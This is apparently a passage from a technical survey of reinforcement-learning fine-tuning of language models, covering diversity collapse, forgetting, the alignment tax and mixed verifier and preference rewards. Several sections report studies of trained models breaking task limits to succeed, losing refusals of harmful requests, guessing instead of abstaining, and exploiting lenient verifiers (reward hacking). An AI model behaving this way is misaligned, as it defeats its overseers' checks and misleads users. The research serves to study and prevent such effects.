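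Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 sequences are correct. The reference model generates a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so the first token can't directly affect its choice of the last. Dymetman trained the policy on the exact gradient, with no sampling noise, for a range of β.

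| 1/β | Entropy (nats) | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest widely spread |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

At 1/β = 5, three sequences hold 97% of the probability, and at 1/β = 10, a single sequence does. The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats and gives about 49% of its probability to the six correct sequences that the policy has largely stopped producing.

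The number of sequences falls from nine to three because the policy has limited memory. It can be right every time only if the middle token determines the first, so each middle token can go with only one first token. This allows at most three correct sequences, and copying the previous token each time produces 000, 111 and 222.

The fall from three sequences to one must come from the path that training takes, not from the policy's limited memory. A policy spread over all three sequences is just as accurate as one that always writes 000, and it can be closer to the reference model, so it scores higher on the objective. Dymetman found the same problem with a policy that could use both earlier tokens and could therefore represent the filtered model. It still collapsed when β was small, though much less if training started from a solution found with a moderate β.

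The prime-number example shows how the path training takes can favour common answers. Suppose training adjusts the log-weight of each answer directly. The average update to an answer's log-weight is proportional to the answer's probability multiplied by its reward minus the average reward. At the start, this product is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16 for adding the primes in order and 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.08 for the round-sums method. The more common method's log-weight rises faster, so the ratio of the two probabilities grows beyond the original two to one, even though both methods earn the same reward.

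Dymetman calls the collapse a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. The toy example shows that it can happen without sampling noise or verifier errors, but a model with 27 possible outputs can't show how severe it would be in a large network.

### Training towards the filtered model

If the filtered model is the best target, developers could aim at it directly. The usual KL, from the policy to the target, doesn't work here because it is infinite for any policy that ever gives a wrong answer. The KL in the other direction, from the filtered model to the policy, is finite and penalises the policy for neglecting correct answers. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use a family of measures called α-divergences, which run from this second direction at α = 0 to the usual one at α = 1. Their method gives each answer y the reward

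(filtered model's probability of y / policy's probability of y)^(1−α) − 1

and caps it at 10. A wrong answer always gets −1, because its probability under the filtered model is zero. Consider a correct answer with a probability of 10% under the filtered model. With α = 0.25, it gets 4.6 if the policy produces it only 1% of the time, but −0.65 if the policy produces it 40% of the time. The policy therefore gains more by reviving a neglected solution than by repeating a favourite. With α = 0.999, the reward is almost exactly zero in both cases, so the method behaves like ordinary pass-or-fail training.

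Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a mathematical proof, so lucky guesses are ruled out. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. They ran GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) | Entropy of the lemmas used (nats) |
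|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |

The last column measures how much the proofs varied in the lemmas and theorems they used. GRPO without a penalty sharply reduced this variety. On one problem the researchers examined, all 16 of its sampled proofs were identical.

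Choosing α lets developers trade accuracy on one attempt for coverage over many. A low α gave the best pass@256 of all the methods tested, solving three more problems (1.5 points) than GRPO with a strong KL penalty and 15 more than GRPO without a penalty. The strong KL penalty preserved coverage nearly as well as the new method, but it lowered pass@1 by 9.3 points. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, a weak penalty, with β a hundred times smaller, failed to preserve coverage. The models and tasks also differed, so the size of the penalty may not be the only reason for the different results.

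### Variety under preference rewards

Researchers noticed the loss of variety in RLHF before RLVR became common. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF models did better than supervised fine-tuned models on unfamiliar prompts but gave substantially less varied answers.

In theory, losing variety is a more basic problem for preference scores than for verifiable rewards, because a reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score. Even a perfectly optimised policy therefore converges on the single highest-scoring answer as β shrinks.

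In our earlier example, a reward model scores eight equally correct answers from 2.00 to 2.07 in steps of 0.01. Suppose the reference model gives each of them equally often. A verifier would leave each at 12.5% for any β. The differences between the learned scores may be pure noise, but with those scores the optimal policy gives the top answer 23% of the time at β = 0.05, 63% at β = 0.01 and 86% at β = 0.005.

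Disagreement between people can disappear from the model's answers in the same way. If 70% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley-Terry model scores A 0.85 higher. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy gives A 70% of the time at β = 1, which matches the labellers. At β = 0.1, it gives A 99.98% of the time, even though the reward model measured the preferences correctly.

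A real reward model can also favour one style across many prompts. In Viswanathan and colleagues' experiment, for example, the policy filled its answers with hedging words. Pass@k can't measure that kind of uniformity, since open-ended questions often have no correct answer to check against. The pass@k experiments above show that verifiable rewards can reduce variety, but they don't include a policy trained only on preference scores, so they can't show whether preference scores would reduce it more on the same task.

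### Does low entropy limit later training?

GRPO learns only from groups that contain both correct and wrong answers, so lost variety can slow the next round of training. If an earlier round cut a model's success rate on some type of problem from 2% to 0.1%, the share of such groups, with eight answers per prompt, would fall about 19-fold, from 15% to 0.8%.

In Chen and colleagues' run, the share of problems with at least seven correct answers out of eight rose from 16% to 64%, so by the end the model could learn little more from most of the training problems. New, harder problems would again produce a mix of right and wrong answers, but only if the model still sometimes tried an approach that worked on them. Raising the temperature may not bring such approaches back, since it helped little in Yue and colleagues' experiment.

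Supervised training can avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on what the model already samples. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, had a higher pass@k than the model it started from at every k they tested. In *Select and Improve*, a few worked examples of two-part chains had a similar effect on a smaller scale, because reinforcement learning could extend them.

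The evidence that low entropy itself holds back later training is still indirect. None of these studies tested it directly by taking two checkpoints with the same accuracy but different variety in their answers, training both on the same new problems, and comparing what they learned.

### When low variety does no harm

Many uses need only one correct answer. Someone who asks for the sum of the primes below 20 doesn't care whether the model could also have found it another way. If the model gets one attempt and nobody can check the result, pass@1 is the relevant measure. In the Lean experiment, GRPO without a KL penalty scored 8 points higher on pass@1 than the α = 0.25 model. Even when only one answer is needed, losing variety is harmless only if the remaining approach also works on users' problems.

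Extra attempts help most when a tool such as a proof checker or a set of unit tests can identify the successful one. In the Lean experiment, the untrained model overtook the model trained with GRPO at about 16 attempts per problem. A developer who plans to run hundreds of attempts on hard theorems therefore has good reason to accept somewhat lower accuracy on the first attempt.

Variety also matters when there is no single correct answer, as in fiction, brainstorming or questions on which people reasonably disagree. A verifier usually can't score these tasks, so developers tend to train on preference scores. With these scores, even a perfectly optimised policy loses variety as β falls.

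## Does the model keep its other abilities and its aligned behaviour?

A model trained on mathematics still has to write code, follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and admit when it doesn't know something. A typical RLVR run doesn't reward these behaviours, and the KL divergence that developers log usually covers only the training prompts. Within a single task, this KL divergence often predicts losses elsewhere, but it predicts them less well across tasks and can miss dangerous changes altogether.

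### Forgetting and KL divergence

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities during new training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning cause. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, with dozens of settings for each method. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and coding. At the same accuracy on the new task, supervised fine-tuning lowered these scores substantially, while GRPO left them almost unchanged.

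Shenfeld and colleagues used a small image classifier to study what predicts forgetting, because they needed more training runs than were practical with language models. The classifier first learned to recognise items of clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, then trained further on the digits alone. It answered with a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different policies were equally accurate. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. A quadratic curve in KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the same curve fitted both training methods. Measures of how far the parameters had moved explained at most 58%. In the language-model experiments, KL explained 71%.

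These figures use the KL from the reference model to the policy, measured on the new task. The usual penalty uses the opposite direction. The gap between the two widens as accuracy nears 100%. Raising a success rate from 50% to 99% requires at least 1.61 nats in the direction used here and 0.64 in the usual one. Raising it further to 99.99% adds 2.30 nats to the first minimum but only about 0.06 to the second. In the classifier experiment, the usual KL still explained 93% of the variation, so the direction mattered little there.

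### Training on the model's own answers

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, GRPO trains on the policy's own answers and makes wrong answers less likely. To separate these two effects, Shenfeld and colleagues tried two more methods on the science questions. One trained only on the policy's own correct answers and caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. The other, SimPO, made wrong answers less likely but used fixed answers from other sources, and it gave results similar to supervised fine-tuning. The methods that used the policy's own answers also reached the same accuracy with a smaller KL divergence, so the benefit seems to come from training on the policy's own answers.

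Limiting forgetting doesn't require reinforcement learning. In the classifier experiment, supervised training on labels drawn from the filtered model (the reference model restricted to correct answers) caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that training on a binary reward leads to the fully correct policy closest to the reference model. One assumption is that each round fits the correct answers from the current policy almost perfectly before the next round starts. Real gradient steps fit them much less closely. In the prime-number example in the previous section, such steps favoured the more common correct method, so the policy moved away from the filtered model. The experiments therefore support the claim that training on a binary reward tends to keep KL low, but not that it always reaches the lowest possible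 KL.

### Why a second study found a weaker link

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on one of three tasks: instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, on MATH and on two sets of safety prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 14.6 points on MMLU with GRPO and lost nothing on the other tests. Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on the other tests by an average of 38.5 points.

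But the correlation coefficient between KL and forgetting, across models, methods and tasks, was only 0.52, so a straight line in KL explains about a quarter of the variation (R² = 0.27). The results for the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, suggest why. Each cell gives the KL from reference to policy, then the average loss on other tasks in percentage points.

| Training method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
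|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on the starting model's own correct answers | 52.4, 6.9 | 39.3, 34.6 | 796.7, 25.3 |
| Supervised, on a larger model's answers | 61.1, 26.2 | 48.4, 28.9 | 1,254.7, 24.2 |
| GRPO | 2.6, 1.6 | 4.1, 0.3 | 70.6, −0.6 |

GRPO on Countdown produced a larger KL than any of the MMLU or IFEval runs, yet the model lost no performance on other tasks. KL values on Countdown are on a different scale, so pooling the tasks hides the pattern within each one. When calculated for each task from the published figures, the correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. Each correlation rests on only six runs and mostly reflects the large gap between GRPO and supervised fine-tuning. Among the supervised runs, higher KL often went with less forgetting. The KL estimates also came from only 100 examples, which adds noise.

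The first row of the table seems to conflict with the classifier experiment, because correct answers sampled from the starting model are samples from the filtered model, and training on them should keep the KL low. The model probably overfitted, since it had at most five answers per prompt to learn from. When Chen and colleagues drew new answers at the start of every pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent.

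*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compared KL with drops in IFEval and MATH scores after several kinds of training on new facts. Its mixed results are another reason for caution. A larger KL went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, although there were again only six runs for each model and test.

### Does the usual KL penalty prevent forgetting?

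Even if KL predicts forgetting, penalising KL may not help. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one. The balance between learning and forgetting was similar, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports that removing the penalty from GRPO made little difference on image tasks.

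Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that handle both images and text on five recent reasoning tasks in sequence. Reinforcement learning caused considerable forgetting, and GRPO's KL penalty slowed learning on new tasks without preventing the forgetting. They argue that this is because the penalty restrains the policy only on the new task's prompts, whereas forgetting depends on how the model's answers to the old tasks change.

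They also prove what a KL measured on the old task would guarantee. If K is the KL for whole answers to old prompts, and rewards run from 0 to 1, then

loss on the old task ≤ √(K/2)

To guarantee a loss of at most 5 percentage points, K has to be below 0.005 nats. Above 2 nats, the formula guarantees nothing, because its limit on the loss exceeds 100 percentage points. KL values of several nats or more are common in training. Real losses at those values may be much smaller than the limit, but the formula can't rule out a complete loss of the old ability.

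A stronger KL penalty sometimes preserves more of the model's existing abilities. *Where to Look* (2026) applied GRPO to a model that had learned from examples to move through a scene to a given viewpoint. The model's success rate fell from 24.8% to 15.0% with β = 0.05, and to 9.4% with β = 0.01. In the Tülu 3 experiments described earlier, GSM8K runs with a larger KL divergence also tended to score lower on average across many other tests.

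### The alignment tax

Developers first noticed these losses in RLHF and called them the alignment tax, meaning the benchmark ability that a model loses when trained to behave as people prefer. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) is the best-known early case. Lambert recounts that its developers saw scores fall on public language benchmarks and added a term to the objective that rewarded the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text. Up to a constant, this term is a penalty on the KL from the pretraining data to the policy. Unlike the usual KL penalty, it therefore measures change on text outside the RLHF prompts.

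More recent models still show the alignment tax, though its size varies. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) used a preference reward to train an adapter, a small add-on to the network whose strength can be adjusted. The table shows scores with the strength set to 0 and 2.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B, at 0 and 2 | Qwen2.5-7B, at 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.8, 60.0 | 71.4, 69.3 |
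| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 57.0, 54.7 | 82.2, 65.5 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 54.3, 61.1 | 56.4, 61.1 |

Qwen lost 17 points in arithmetic, but Llama lost only two, and both became more truthful. These results come from an adjustable adapter rather than a standard RLHF run, so they show that a large loss can occur, but not how much a typical developer's model would lose. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive (2026)* cites other recent evidence that pretrained models beat their aligned versions on reasoning benchmarks.

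The tax also depends on the reward model and the KL penalty. In the experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues described earlier, training on GRM's raw scores lowered MATH accuracy with β = 0.01 but raised it slightly with β = 0.05.

Training with verifiable rewards can also make a model worse at conversation, though the evidence so far suggests that the effect is small. Chen and colleagues measured how often models' answers to general requests beat GPT-4's before and after GRPO on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 41.6% and ended between 41.2% and 43.1%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 36.5% and ended between 34.6% and 36.0%.

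These runs lasted only two passes through the data. With longer training, the effects of the two rewards might diverge, because a learned score keeps changing the policy even when every answer is correct. None of these studies trained the same model on each reward and compared the losses at the same KL.

### Refusing harmful requests

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful prompts before and after training on mathematics or code. A classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. RLVR lowered the share of harmful answers by an average of 3.2 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by about 25. They conclude that RLVR maintains safety.

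The starting models differ in an important way that the average does not show. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on the largest set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.1 | 28.2 |
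| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9 | 50.3 |

The improvement comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which answered most harmful requests to begin with. All three RLVR runs that started from an instruction-tuned model, the kind that developers would deploy, produced more harmful answers on this set. The rise for the 32-billion-parameter model is too large to be sampling error, although its results on the four smaller sets barely changed. RLVR did far less damage than supervised fine-tuning, but the claim that it "maintains safety" is too strong. Cho and colleagues used very small KL penalties (β of 0.001 or less) and didn't vary them, so their results can't show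 whether a larger penalty would have prevented the increase in harmful answers.

They also prove that the optimal policy keeps the reference model's safety rate if success and safety are independent. For a pass-or-fail reward, this follows because the filtered model's safety rate equals the rate among the reference model's correct answers. If breaking a rule makes success more likely, safety falls. Suppose the reference model completes a task within the rules 25% of the time, completes it by breaking them 25% of the time, and fails without breaking them the other 50%. It follows the rules 75% of the time, but the filtered model follows them 50% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the reference model.

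*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) measured this effect in tasks with limits on what the model was allowed to do. The starting model completed the task within tight limits in 72.9% of attempts. After training that rewarded only completion, the figure fell to 25.0%. When the reward also subtracted points for violations, the figure rose to 91.7%. A program checked for violations, so the second reward was as verifiable as the first.

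The proof is less informative about harmful requests outside the training set. An optimal policy would answer them exactly as the reference model does, because they earn no reward. But in a real network, the same parameters produce the model's proofs and its refusals, so training can change the refusals too.

### Admitting uncertainty

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so guessing always scores at least as well as abstaining. Suppose a model says "I don't know" to half of a set of factual questions, answers 10% correctly and gets 40% wrong. If training on other questions stops it from abstaining without teaching it new facts, it will get 20% right and 80% wrong. The number of confident mistakes doubles, although the KL is again only 0.69 nats.

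Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this part of an "RLVR tax" in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They compared related models on factual questions. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The last two columns cover only questions that all the compared models attempted.

| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
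|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5 | 0.598 |
| 14B, supervised on reasoning | 102 | 10.5 | 0.692 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0 | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4 | 0.591 |
| 32B, supervised on reasoning | 76 | 17.5 | 0.640 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5 | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6 | 0.317 |

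At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the models trained by reinforcement learning almost never abstain, but neither do the models with only supervised training on reasoning, so reinforcement learning can't be the only cause. DeepSeek-R1 also abstains much less than DeepSeek-V3, but its confidence predicts its accuracy better.

Developers could reward the model for abstaining. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a reward of b for a verdict nobody checks and r for an attempt that passes a check. If attempts succeed with probability p, their average reward is p × r, so training should favour attempts when p × r exceeds b. In their code experiments, a model could call a program correct without proof, or call it buggy and supply an input on which it fails. One model's bug reports were valid 73.5% of the time before training. With r = 1, any b above 0.735 would therefore give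 "correct" a higher average reward than a bug report, even on buggy programs.

The rule worked well across seven set-ups. No run with p × r above b ended with the model nearly always choosing the unchecked verdict, while most runs with p × r well below b did. When p × r was just below b, training sometimes improved the attempts quickly enough to prevent this outcome. But when attempts were rewarded too heavily, with p × r at three times b, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

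When a model abstains by answering "I don't know", the verdict is "unchecked". The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved about 70% of the grade-school problems it attempted. If a correct answer earns 1, a reward above 0.7 for abstaining risks teaching the model to decline nearly every question. With a reward of 0.3, the ideal policy would answer whenever it had more than a 30% chance of being right, but training shifts the model's behaviour on all questions at once, so the model may not learn such a fine distinction.

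### Following instructions

The evidence on instruction following is mixed. Tu and colleagues cite studies in which models trained for long reasoning became worse at obeying constraints on format and content, especially in long answers. They also report that RLVR improved performance on IFBench, which tests 58 kinds of constraint that were absent from training. These results may both be right, since the improvement came from rewarding the model for following constraints. In *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing*, GRPO on other tasks mostly preserved instruction following, but those runs were short and weren't designed to produce very long reasoning.

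### What a low KL can hide

The average KL can stay close to zero while behaviour on rare prompts reverses. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with something dangerous, and the reference model refuses it 99% of the time while the trained policy refuses it 1% of the time. The KL on that prompt is at least 4.5 nats, but it adds only 0.00045 nats to the average over all 10,000 prompts. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.005, the penalty grows by about two millionths of the reward for one correct answer.

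A developer would probably not notice the change by sampling either, because a batch of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such request.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, calculate how much reward later training could destroy within a fixed average KL. For small changes, the worst-case loss is about σ × √(2 × KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. This is the earlier square-root law in reverse, so the KL that allows a given gain also allows an equally large loss. They trained five models for safety and then fine-tuned them on GSM8K. Safety and helpfulness both fell as KL grew, and helpfulness nearly collapsed at about 0.3 nats per token. Larger models degraded less.

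KL divergence also doesn't measure whether a change is good or bad, so a policy that stays close to its reference model keeps that model's faults as well as its good behaviour. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues, for preference rewards, that the penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows the effect with a verifier that accepts some exploits. In one experiment, training with a weak penalty or none brought the share of exploits among accepted answers about 10 percentage points below the filtered model's, and accuracy reached 97.8%. Raising the penalty weight β to 0.3 returned exploits to the filtered model's share and cut accuracy to 82.1%.

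## Can one model be trained on both kinds of reward?

Most developers want one model that solves mathematics problems correctly and also writes helpful answers to questions that no program can check. Several groups have trained a single model on both rewards and improved it at both tasks. The hard cases are those where the rewards conflict, such as a well-written answer with a wrong number. The simplest way to combine the rewards is to add them, but in the Tülu 3 trials this gave noisier results and lower arithmetic accuracy than the verifier alone.

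### Mixing tasks in one run

If each prompt uses only one of the two rewards, they can't conflict over the same answer. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on both mathematics problems, where a checker graded the answers, and real chatbot requests, where a reward model scored them. They used an online version of DPO, in which the current policy writes new answers at every step and the software picks a preferred and a rejected one. It picked a random correct answer and a random wrong one for mathematics, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers for chat.

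The table shows the results in per cent. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers the policy's answers to a baseline's. Arena-Hard consists of difficult user requests.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
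| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Joint training kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics and slightly beat chat-only training on both preference tests. When the stages were separate, their order mattered a great deal. The model's accuracy in mathematics ended 14 points below its starting level when chat training came last.

The preference scores aren't a fair comparison, because the chat-only run used 1,000 chat prompts, the joint run 50,000 and the run that ended with chat 100,000. The KL settings also differed. The mathematics stages used β = 0.1 but replaced the reference model with the current policy at every step, so the KL penalty didn't keep the policy close to its starting point. The chat stages used β = 0.01 and a fixed reference model, which evidently didn't stop chat training from reducing the model's mathematics performance.

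In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that chat training had almost the opposite effect. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model, using PPO with no KL penalty and 5,000 prompts per stage.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2026 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
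| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half each, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Half each, verifier for mathematics | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Mathematics (verifier), then chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics (verifier) | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Chat training raised the pretrained Qwen model's MATH-500 accuracy by 7.6 points but lowered Llama's by 12.4. The starting models probably explain much of the difference. Llama's developers had already trained it to follow instructions, which left more room for its accuracy to fall, while a pretrained Qwen model may improve with almost any reward, as the experiments with random labels suggest. The reward models and algorithms also differed.

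The second and third rows allow a rare direct comparison between a verifier and a preference-trained reward model, because both runs used the same mathematics prompts in the same order. The run trained with the verifier scored one point higher on MATH-500 and 1.8 points higher on AIME. But the runs were compared after equal training, not at equal KL divergence.

In the mixed runs, using the verifier for the mathematics half raised the MATH-500 score by 2.4 points (12 problems) and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.5 points. The two-stage runs did best in mathematics when the verifier came first, but they had twice the training of the mixed runs. Together, the two studies don't support a general rule about which reward should come last.

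Mixing rewards in one run also requires setting their relative scale. Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's. With PPO, this divisor affects how strongly chat prompts change the policy compared with mathematics prompts. GRPO would cancel the divisor because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

When training mixes tasks, the source of each prompt determines which reward is used, so the two rewards don't conflict over the same answer. If a chat request includes a calculation, the reward model scores the answer and no verifier checks the calculation.

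### Grading answers within the checker's verdict

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, apply both rewards to the same answer. In their method, HERO, the checker's verdict puts each answer in one of two narrow bands, and a reward model's score sets its position within the band:

passing answer: reward = 1 − a + 2a × s

failing answer: reward = −a + 2a × s

Here s runs from 0 for the lowest-scoring answer with that verdict to 1 for the highest, and a is half the width of the band. With a = 0.05, passing answers get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05, and failing ones between −0.05 and 0.05. A failing answer therefore always gets a lower reward than a passing one, however high the reward model scores it.

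Suppose a policy gives five answers to the prime-number prompt, and the checker accepts only digits. The last three columns show the GRPO advantages from each reward.

| Answer | Verdict | Score | HERO reward | Advantage, score only | Advantage, checker only | Advantage, HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77, clear working | Pass | 6 | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.22 | 1.32 |
| 77, muddled working | Pass | 2 | 0.95 | −0.86 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
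| "Seventy-seven" | Fail | 5 | 0.05 | 0.75 | −0.82 | −0.73 |
| 78, polished working | Fail | 4 | 0.025 | 0.22 | −0.82 | −0.78 |
| No final answer | Fail | 1 | −0.05 | −1.40 | −0.82 | −0.93 |

Training on the raw scores would make a correct answer less likely and the polished but wrong answer, 78, more likely. HERO avoids both mistakes and still gives clear working a higher reward than muddled working. The answer "seventy-seven" is correct but in the wrong format. HERO ranks it first among the failures, but training still makes it less likely.

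The bands protect the policy only when a group contains both passes and failures. If all the answers fail, standard GRPO's rescaling cancels the width of the band. For the last three answers alone, the advantages are 0.98, 0.39 and −1.37 whether they are computed from the raw scores or the HERO rewards. In such a group, HERO trains on the reward model alone, which provides a signal where the checker gives none but leaves the policy fully exposed to the reward model's errors. When Tao and colleagues trained with only the reward model on problems that the checker couldn't handle, MATH-500 accuracy fell from about 75% to almost zero within 100 steps, while the reward kept rising.

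HERO also multiplies each prompt's rewards by a weight that grows with the spread of the reward model's scores. Dividing by the standard deviation would cancel this weight too, so it has an effect only if the software applies it after the division. Tao and colleagues report that the weighting raised average accuracy on tests with easily checked answers from 60.8% to 62.0%.

After brief supervised fine-tuning, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 mathematics problems without a KL penalty. Each cell gives average accuracy on four tests with easily checked answers, then on two with hard-to-check answers, which GPT-4o graded.

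| Training problems | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4, 54.6 | 58.3, 57.1 | 62.0, 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1, 53.7 | 47.4, 54.2 | 56.8, 56.5 |
| Half of each | 55.1, 54.0 | 56.1, 58.9 | 58.8, 64.1 |

HERO scored highest in every row, but its lead was smaller when the checker rarely accepted an answer. The reward model's results on all four easy tests are identical in the last two rows, so one row may contain a copying error. Training on a plain weighted sum of the two rewards gave scores between 55.9% and 58.7% on the easy tests, no real improvement over the checker alone. Grading the failures helped more than grading the passes. On one of the hard tests, accuracy was 62.2% with neither graded, 65.2% with only passes graded, 68.4% with only failures graded and 73.2% with both graded.

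These tests measured only accuracy, not whether people would like the answers more. The reward model was trained on mathematics solutions with checkable answers, not on general preferences.

A check can also act as a gate on open-ended tasks. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes a reward model that estimates how likely an answer is to beat a fixed reference answer. The reward drops to zero if the answer contains invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language. Both kinds of gate always give the check priority when it disagrees with the reward model. This works for faults that the check can detect, but it prevents a large gain in helpfulness from outweighing a small error.

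### Turning preferences into yes-or-no questions

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (*RLBFF*, 2025) changed the preference data instead of combining two rewards. They started from about 41,000 prompts, each with two answers and written reviews of both. A language model turned the reviews into judgements on specific principles, such as "code readability: no". They kept only principles that every reviewer of an answer had raised in similar words, which cut 1.2 million judgements to about 100,000. They then trained a reward model to predict, yes or no, whether an answer to a prompt satisfies a given principle.

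Although the labels are binary, the reward is a graded score, ln P(yes) − ln P(no). It is 2.2 if the model is 90% sure that an answer satisfies the principle and 4.6 if it is 99% sure. Two answers that both satisfy the principle can therefore get different rewards. GRPO trains on that difference, which carries the same risks as training on any other graded score.

Training Qwen3-32B with this reward raised its score on Arena Hard v2, a newer version of the benchmark above, from 44.0% to 55.6%. Training it with a Bradley-Terry reward model built from similar preference data raised the score to 47.5%. On WildBench, a set of real user requests, the score rose from 67.6 to 70.3 with the yes-or-no reward and fell to 67.4 with the Bradley-Terry one. However, the yes-or-no reward model wrote out its reasoning before each verdict and the Bradley-Terry model didn't, which may explain part of the difference.

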